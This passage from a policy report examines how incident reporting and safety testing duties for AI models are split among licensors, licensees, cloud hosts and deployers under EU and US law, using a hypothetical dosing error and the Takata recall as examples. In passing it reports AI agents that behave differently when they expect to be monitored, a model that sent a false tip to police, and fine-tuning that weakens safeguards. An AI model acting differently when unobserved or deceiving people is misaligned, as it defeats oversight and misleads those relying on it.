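| AI Act, Article 26(5), from December 2027 or August 2028 | Deployer of a high-risk system to the provider, then the authorities | Immediately; 24 hours in the draft guidance | Yes, if the system is high-risk |
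| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system to the national authority or the AI Office | 2, 10 or 15 days | Only if it cannot reach the provider |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Provider of a model with systemic risk to the AI Office | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | No |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developer to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are at imminent risk | No |
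| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developer to the state | 72 hours | No |
| White House statement, October 2026 | AI companies; recipient unclear | Immediately | Unclear |

### The running example hour by hour

Suppose the patient receives the wrong dose in an EU country today, becomes seriously ill and survives. The licensor has signed the Code of Practice. In this version, every company acts reasonably quickly and some do more than the law requires.

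| Hours after the injury | Event | Legal duty today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The patient falls ill, and the clinic suspects the software | No AI Act duty for the clinic yet; national medical rules may require a report |
| 20 | The clinic calls the health-software firm | The firm has 10 days to report to the device authority |
| 72 | The firm reproduces the error and suspects the weights | No general duty to tell the licensor |
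| 96 | The firm asks the licensor for help | The licensor has 15 days to report to the AI Office |
| 260 | The firm's deadline expires | The device authority has the firm's report |
| 456 | The licensor's deadline expires | The AI Office has the licensor's report |
| 500 | The phone user asks a question with the same rare phrasing and gets a wrong dose | The phone maker had no warning |

The phone user is hurt almost 17 days after the licensor learned of the problem, although nobody has missed a deadline. The health-software firm's other clinics should have received a safety notice by then if the firm took corrective action. The device authority and the AI Office each have a report, but no rule clearly requires them to compare reports or to contact the phone maker. The cloud host's customers are still using the flawed model.

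The licensor could email all its customers at hour 97. It would have good reason to, since a company that knows of a danger and says nothing may have to justify its silence in court. But the warning could also alarm customers and invite claims, so the licensor might prefer to wait until it was certain about the cause, which might take weeks with a rare phrasing.

The warning could also stop much earlier. If the firm worked around the error with a filter and never told the licensor about it, the licensor would have nothing to report. If the phone user had been the first victim, the phone maker would have had no duty under the AI Act to report the injury, because a general assistant is probably not high-risk. The EU's general product safety law might require the phone maker to report it, but nobody has tested whether a wrong answer counts as an accident caused by the phone.

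The clinic can now choose whether to inform the firm, but it will have to do so promptly when the postponed rules apply. The later steps will stay the same, so the phone user would still get no warning.

### What car recalls require

American car law covers defects in a part that several manufacturers share. Under the federal rule 49 CFR 573.3, if only one carmaker installed the part, a report from either that carmaker or the part's maker is enough. But if several carmakers installed it, the part's maker must report the part and each carmaker must report its own vehicles. Reports are due within five working days after the company determines that the defect affects safety. They go to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes them, so a carmaker that has not noticed a problem can learn about it from a rival's recall.

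In the running example, this rule would require the licensor, the health-software firm and the phone maker to report incidents, and any of them could be the first to do so. Some reports may be duplicates, but duplicates are most useful when companies share a part, because a defect in it may look like an isolated fault to each company that installed it.

Takata's airbags illustrate both the scale of the problem and the limits of the rule. The company's inflators could burst after years of heat and humidity and throw metal fragments at the people in the car. About 67 million of them were in American vehicles from 19 carmakers, and they killed at least 28 people in the United States.

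In 2004 an inflator burst in a Honda in Alabama and injured the driver. According to a 2014 New York Times investigation, Honda told Takata about the accident, and the companies treated it as an anomaly. Honda recalled about 4,000 cars in November 2008, but Takata did not declare its inflators defective nationwide until May 2015. Later that year Takata admitted knowing of a defect and failing to report it in time, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to fraud for giving carmakers false test data.

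These delays happened even though both the part's maker and the carmakers had to report defects. They happened partly because the five-day period starts only when a company determines that it has a safety defect, so a company can gain time by continuing to investigate. Still, Honda began its recalls more than six years before Takata's nationwide declaration. If Takata alone had been allowed or required to report, the public would probably have waited longer. One case can't show how well the rule works in general, but this one is a strong argument against relying on the licensor alone.

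An AI rule could avoid part of the delay by starting the reporting period earlier. A licensee might have to report once it has reproduced a wrong answer that seriously injured someone, even if it doesn't yet know which layer caused the error. It could correct the report later, as Article 73 already allows.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of connected products, comes closer to filling the gap between the health-software firm and the licensor. Under Article 13(6), a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component, even an open-source one, must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component. If the manufacturer has developed a fix, it must share the relevant code or documentation. This duty starts on 11 December 2027.

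The duty to report to authorities began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. All three go through a single platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The response team normally passes the information to its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale. The manufacturer must also inform the affected users.

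If similar rules covered dosing errors, the firm would have to call the licensor at hour 72, whereas now it can choose not to. An authority would get its first report within a day or so, and one platform would hold reports that now go to separate offices. The Act also requires manufacturers to keep a list of the main software components in their products. A phone maker could use such a list to check within minutes whether a published warning applied to its phones, even if its licence was confidential, as long as the list named the exact model version.

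The Act as written does not cover the wrong dose. It covers weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, and it exempts products covered by the EU's medical device law. It would probably apply if the rare phrasing let an outsider take control of the phone's assistant. A company therefore has firmer duties to report a flaw that lets someone steal data than one that gives people the wrong dose.

A rule for AI models could combine the two precedents. Each company would report serious injuries to one public body and notify the licensor. The licensor would then have to forward any confirmed warning to everyone it had supplied with the affected version. Cloud hosts would pass the warning on to their own customers, whom the licensor may not know. For models with open weights, the public body would publish the warning.

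### Duplicate reports and confidentiality

Under such a rule, the patient's injury could produce three reports, from the clinic, the firm and the licensor. An authority that counted them separately would overestimate the danger, and a small clinic would spend time on a form that added little. Companies already face this problem under the AI Act. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) advises those with duties under both Article 73 and Article 55 to align their two processes.

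A shared case number would solve most of this problem. The clinic would open the case with a report that could be a few lines long. The firm would then add its instructions and settings, and the licensor would add its tests of the original weights. Too many trivial reports would be a bigger problem, because officials might overlook the important ones. The duty to file individual reports should therefore be limited to serious injuries and close calls. Companies could send totals for the rest, as American carmakers do in their quarterly reports of complaints and claims.

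Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle. The clinic has to protect the patient's medical record, the firm may not want rivals to see its instructions, and the licensor may treat its customer list as a trade secret. But a warning can be useful without any of this information. It could give the model version, the kind of question that triggers the error, the wrong answer and a temporary precaution, while the public body holds the confidential details.

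Publishing the exact phrasing that triggers a dosing error would do little harm and would help other companies test their products. Publishing the phrasing for a flaw that helps people make weapons could be dangerous, so the body should send those details only to companies that can correct or block the flaw, and publish them once most copies are corrected. The Cyber Resilience Act similarly allows a response team to delay sharing a report in exceptional cases. Any delay in publishing should have a limit, because otherwise a licensor that is slow to correct its model would benefit from the secrecy.

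### Reports as evidence in court

A candid report can include what failed, which safeguards were missing and when the company found out. Hoefer points out that these details help people prevent the next incident, but are just as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor. The dates mattered in the Philadelphia incident, where the model sent its false tip in July and Anthropic discovered it in late September. The police heard about it in early October and criticised the delay of roughly two months.

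Suppose a report would raise the patient's chance of winning 1 million from the licensor from 40% to 70%, adding 300,000 to the licensor's expected costs. If the licensor keeps quiet, each further victim has a 40% chance of winning the same sum, which adds 400,000. On these figures, reporting saves the licensor money only if the warning prevents more than 0.75 further injuries on average. A licensor has a financial reason to say nothing if it thinks the phrasing is too rare to hurt anyone else, or if it expects its licensees to pay for any further injuries.

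Existing protections for companies that report incidents are weak. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that, under the Commission's reporting template for models with systemic risk, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A victim's lawyer could still try to use the facts in it. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, reporting does not in itself increase a company's liability, but that rule does not keep the report's contents out of court. California exempts reports under SB 53 from its public records law, which keeps them from journalists and competitors but not necessarily from a judge.

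According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an item on a software vendor's website, the White House task force is urging agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. If this is accurate, companies would have less reason to fear fines but would still fear lawsuits from victims. The task force also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats is close to expiring.

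Full secrecy would be unfair to victims. The patient in the running example may have no other way to learn that the error came from the model, and the phone user may need the licensor's report to prove that the licensor knew of the danger 17 days earlier. American aviation law offers a compromise. Nobody can use the National Transportation Safety Board's own accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but victims can use much of the factual material investigators collected.

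A similar rule for AI could keep a company's analysis of what went wrong out of civil trials but still let victims obtain its logs, its test results and the date it learned of the problem. Only companies that reported on time should get the protection. A licensor that waited until the phone user was hurt would have to hand over its analysis too.

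## Who should test what before and after release

The licensor, the health-software firm and the phone maker could each have found the wrong dose before any incident, each with a different test. The licensor could have asked the model on its own thousands of dosing questions. The firm could have tested its finished product on the questions that doctors at its clinics ask. The phone maker could have checked what its assistant does when a user asks about medicines.

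### Testing the model and testing the product

A model test examines the weights on their own or with a standard set of tools. Some tests check for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Others measure general tendencies, such as how often the model invents facts or gives way when a user insists on something false. Unmodified copies contain the same weights, so the licensor can run these tests once for everybody. Each host's setup then needs only a quick check that its software hasn't changed the answers.

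If the four companies in the running example each ran a test for dangerous biological knowledge costing 1 million, they would spend 4 million to learn the same thing. The health-software firm probably couldn't run such a test. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency, notes that the necessary expertise is scarce and some of the information may be closely guarded.

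A product test examines the model in use, together with the company's instructions, tools and documents, the people who use the product, and anyone who checks its answers. Suppose the firm's product gives a wrong dose once in 1,000 questions, and the doctors at one clinic catch nine out of ten errors. One wrong dose then reaches a patient for every 10,000 questions. If busier doctors at another clinic catch only half the errors, one reaches a patient for every 2,000 questions, which is five times as many. Both clinics use the same software, so no test of the weights could reveal this difference.

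*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an AI system that did worse in a new setting, though little else had changed. Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine in its offices, and it lost money. A later attempt there, with better models and a second AI agent acting as "CEO", went much better. But at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

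The health-records company Epic sold many hospitals a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on about 38,000 stays at their own hospital and reported in 2021 that it missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and performed well below Epic's own figures. Epic's tool was much simpler than a modern language model, but a clinic that relies on a licensor's medical test scores takes the same risk that the model will perform worse on its own patients.

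### Changes that reopen a model test

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the licensor's test results no longer fully apply to the fine-tuned copy. Williams and colleagues cite research in which training on harmless, widely used data weakened the safeguards of both downloadable models and models available only through the developer's interface.

Later modifications can also make a model more capable. In another study they cite, most of the techniques examined improved test scores more than using five times as much computation in training would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so even a cheap change can make the licensor's test results out of date.

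New tools can have a similar effect without any training. A model that can only describe a cyberattack may be able to carry one out once it can run programs and browse the web. The EU's Code of Practice therefore requires licensors to test their models both with and without tools. But Gardhouse and colleagues argue that a licensor cannot fully anticipate the risks of a particular combination of agent software, tools and surroundings, so some testing has to wait until a licensee has built its product. If the phone maker lets its assistant send messages and make purchases, it should repeat the tests whose results those powers could change.

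A new version of the model affects every licensee at once, so the model tests should be repeated. Under the Code, a licensor also has to update its risk assessment if further training, new tools or a serious incident undermines its earlier conclusion that the model was safe enough.

No rule clearly requires anyone to repeat the licensor's tests on the health-software firm's fine-tuned copy, and the firm may lack the expertise to run them itself. The simplest remedy would be for the licensor to run its tests for dangerous abilities on customers' fine-tuned weights for a fee. For less sensitive tests, it could supply a kit for the firm to run, much as Moonshot does for the hosts of its Kimi models.

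### Testing duties in the EU

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it with standardised methods and state-of-the-art tools. According to the European Commission, this includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Companies that signed the Code must examine at least four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
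- loss of human control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

They have to combine the test results with scenarios, estimates of harm and monitoring after release. Independent evaluators are important to this work. They then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, leaving a margin for what the tests may have missed. If it isn't, they must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess it again.

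Wrong drug doses are not on this list. A licensor could probably comply with the Code without testing its model on dosing questions, unless it had reason to expect dosing errors on a very large scale.

Under Article 53, the licensor must also give documentation to the companies that build on its model, even if they don't ask for it. The Commission's list of contents covers the model's intended tasks, permitted uses, technical specifications, instructions for integration, and the data used in training and testing, but it does not mention test results. A licensor that left out its detailed scores might therefore well be complying. However, the documentation must help these companies understand the model's limitations, so omitting a known weakness in medical arithmetic would be a legal risk.

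The health-software firm has to test the whole product. It uses the licensor's documentation to assess the product's risks, then writes its own documentation with performance figures for the finished system, arrangements for human oversight and limits on use (Teichmann, 2026, *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*).

Article 9 will require the firm to test against measures and thresholds it has set in advance, and Article 15 will require it to state the product's accuracy in the instructions. These duties start in August 2028 for medical products, but medical device law already requires the firm to validate its software.

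The text of the 2026 amendments adopted by the Council of the EU also allows makers of such products, alone or with a future customer, to test them in real conditions before selling them. A trial at one clinic could show the firm how doctors respond to the product's mistakes, which it can't learn from exam questions.

A dose is either right or wrong, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that many agents do work with no single correct answer, such as allocating limited housing assistance, so an accuracy figure may be a poor measure of how well the agent does its job.

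The clinic will have no comparable duty to test. It will have to follow the instructions, make sure the data it enters are relevant, monitor the product and stop using it if it seems dangerous. The phone maker won't have to test its assistant's answers about medicines either, because the assistant is probably not high-risk.

### What a licensee can take from the licensor's results

If the phone maker runs the weights unmodified and adds no powerful tools, it can reasonably rely on the licensor's tests for weapons knowledge. It can also use the licensor's list of known weaknesses to decide what to test. But it should not infer from a good score on a medical exam that its assistant gives correct doses. NIST warns that performance on one task may not be reliable evidence of performance on another, even when the two appear related.

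Even a result on the right task supports only a limited conclusion. If a model answers *n* randomly chosen questions without an error, one can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. Suppose the licensor put 30,000 dosing questions to its model and found no errors:

3 ÷ 30,000 = 1 in 10,000

A group of clinics that asks 20,000 such questions a year should then expect no more than about two wrong answers. After fine-tuning, this limit no longer applies to the firm's copy. If the firm can run only 3,000 test questions of its own and finds no errors, its limit is 1 error in 1,000 answers, or up to 20 wrong answers a year.

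The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble the real ones. If the test writers didn't think of the rare phrasing, a million questions could miss the error. The licensor should therefore explain how it chose its questions, and licensees should add questions from their own users. Licensees could also send the licensor the questions their products got wrong, which would help protect other licensees' customers.

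More testing before release won't catch every problem, so companies also have to watch their products in use. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI agents can appear to follow instructions when they expect to be monitored but behave differently when they don't.

### American guidance

NIST's misuse guidelines are voluntary, and the agency does not appear to have finalized them since the second draft of January 2025. They are mainly for developers, who know most about a model's design and basic abilities. Under the guidelines, companies that adapt or deploy a model can use the developer's information as "a starting point", and should then pay particular attention to adding safeguards before deployment and monitoring for misuse afterwards.

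This is a sensible division, but the guidelines cover only deliberate misuse and explicitly exclude accidents. NIST's more general 2023 framework is closer to the running example. In it, NIST asks organisations to test AI under conditions similar to actual use and to keep monitoring the pre-trained models they build on. The framework does not specify which tests a licensee may leave to its licensor.

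NIST has been working on narrower problems since then. In July 2026 it launched a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). A licensee could use independent grades to check a licensor's figures, but not to test its own finished product. On 24 November NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't, which is open for comment until 22 February. "SI", for "super intelligence", is the US government's new name for AI.

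The division of responsibility has not been settled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

In August 2026, the White House finalised its own voluntary framework for testing frontier models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it had not released the framework by September. The administration later declined to produce key documents about it, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. While the framework stays secret, a licensee cannot tell what it means for a model to have gone through these tests.

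### The dispute over access

Licensors argue, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon, that customers must test their own use. This is a good argument because only customers know details such as the phone maker's own instructions or how carefully the clinic's doctors read the screen.

Deployers reply that they can't properly test a model they can't examine. A company that licenses a model from its developer can prompt it but can't inspect its weights or training data.

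This problem is easy to exaggerate, because the phone maker can ask its own assistant 3,000 questions about medicines without access to the weights. But it could choose those questions much better if it knew where the model tends to fail. For most product tests, knowing the licensor's test results and the model's known failures would help more than access to the weights.

The public evidence mostly supports the deployers' complaint about test results. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) grades developers on how much they disclose, and the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. Companies tend to publish evaluations of their models' abilities and risks, but they give few details of their methods, involve outsiders too little and make the results hard to reproduce. Without those details, a licensee can't tell whether a score would hold on its own serving software.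 Developers were most secretive about training data, training compute, and how their models are used and what effects they have after release.

The drop in transparency scores may exaggerate the change in companies' behaviour. The 2025 edition was the first to revise the original criteria, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* explains, and it graded Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The new criteria may also account for some of the fall in Meta's score from 60 to 31.

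Publishing a model's weights doesn't guarantee good documentation. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the five developers with open weights outscore the eight with closed weights overall, but three of the five (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta) are in the bottom half.

The index measures public disclosure, so it doesn't cover what a large licensee learns under a confidentiality agreement. A small company that accepts the standard terms is less likely to get one. In the EU, the written agreement required from August 2028 should help the health-software firm, but the phone maker will still have to bargain for test results.

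### What deployers test in practice

There is less evidence about deployers' own testing, and some of the best comes from American hospitals. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey and found that, of the hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on local patients' data and 44% had checked them for bias. Most companies that deploy a chatbot have less experience of testing than a hospital does, so they may well check less.

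Monitoring after release is also patchy. NIST (2026) held three workshops on the subject in 2025 and heard repeated calls for guidance on methods such as field studies. Mondaq's *Monitoring AI Systems in Production*, a summary of NIST's findings, reports that there is no standard way to detect a gradual change in a model's performance, and that developers, deployers and app makers each lack information the others have. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring high-risk products, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

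Banks have long checked the models they buy, and their supervisors are now adapting that practice to AI. In a framework for examiners, the US bank regulator OCC (2026) advises that more serious uses may warrant more independent validation. By that reasoning, a simple agent that can move money may need more scrutiny than an advanced model that helps staff draft internal documents. But Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks, so it doesn't oblige them to run any particular test.

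### Tests in the running example

The table sets out a reasonable division of the work. The last column shows how much of it EU law requires, assuming the licensor's model is new and poses systemic risk.

| Test | Who does it | Who receives the result | What triggers a repeat | EU duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities of the original weights | Licensor, with outside evaluators | AI Office; licensees get a summary | New version, further training, new tools | Yes, now |
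| General tendencies, including dosing errors | Licensor | All licensees | New version, confirmed serious error | Only for systemic risks |
| Whether a hosted copy behaves like the original | Cloud host, with the licensor's test kit | Licensor and the host's customers | New version, serving software or settings | No specific duty |
| Safeguards after fine-tuning | Health-software firm, with the licensor's help | Licensor and the firm's outside assessor | Each round of fine-tuning | Partly, as part of the product's assessment |
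| Doses given by the finished medical product | Health-software firm | Outside assessor and clinics | New weights, instructions, documents or tools | Device law now, AI Act from August 2028 |
| How well staff catch errors | Clinic, together with the firm | Firm | New product version, patient group or work routine | Oversight and monitoring from August 2028, but no test |
| The phone assistant's answers about medicines | Phone maker | Licensor, if the error seems to be in the weights | New weights, instructions or tools | No specific AI Act duty |

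The clinic's test can be inexpensive. The firm could include 50 wrong doses in a training exercise and count how many the doctors notice. If doctors catch 45 at one clinic and 25 at another, the second clinic may need a pharmacist's check before it uses the product on patients.

### When a correction breaks a tested product

A licensor's update can invalidate a licensee's product tests even if the new model is better. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same coding problems to the March and June versions of GPT-4. The share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around its code. A human reader would hardly have noticed the marks, but a product that ran the code automatically could have stopped working.

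If the licensor corrects the wrong dose and sends the health-software firm a new version, the firm should compare it with the old one question by question. Suppose the old version made 10 errors on the firm's 1,000 test questions. The new one fixes 8 of them but gets 15 other questions wrong, so it makes 17 errors. The overall score drops only from 99.0% to 98.3%, which the firm might dismiss as chance. But doctors may have learned to look out for the old errors, and none of them has seen the 15 new ones.

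Retesting takes time, and patients remain exposed to the old flaw while the firm works. Suppose it needs four weeks, and the flaw causes 0.1 injuries a week across all its clinics, or 0.4 in total. If the firm instead installs the new version untested, there is a 5% chance of a new flaw that causes one injury a week:

0.05 × 4 = 0.2 injuries on average

On these figures, installing the correction at once is safer than waiting. But the firm can probably do better than either by blocking the rare phrasing while it retests, if the licensor has told it what the phrasing is.

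A licensee that rents the model may not be able to finish testing a new version before the old one is retired. In 2025 Anthropic promised customers at least 60 days' notice before it retired a publicly released model. With only 60 days' notice, a company that needed 90 days to retest its product and get an assessor's approval would have to withdraw the product for a month or run it on a version it had not finished testing.

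The health-software firm has its own copy of the weights, so it could keep the old version for years. The EU's transitional rules may even encourage this.

A sensible licence would require the licensor to keep the old version available long enough for licensees to test the new one, but would set a deadline for replacing a version with a dangerous flaw. The licensor would describe its changes and supply the questions that exposed the flaw, and each licensee would confirm when it had installed the correction. A licensee that missed the deadline would have to block the affected use.

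Regulators can also make updates easier by approving the tests in advance. Under guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration finalised in December 2024, the maker of an AI medical device can seek approval for specified future changes and the tests each change must pass. The EU's AI Act also allows for changes that the provider planned in the original assessment. The health-software firm could therefore set out at the start how it will test a corrected version of the model. An assessor would probably accept such a plan for a small correction, but probably not for a new model the licensor had trained from scratch.
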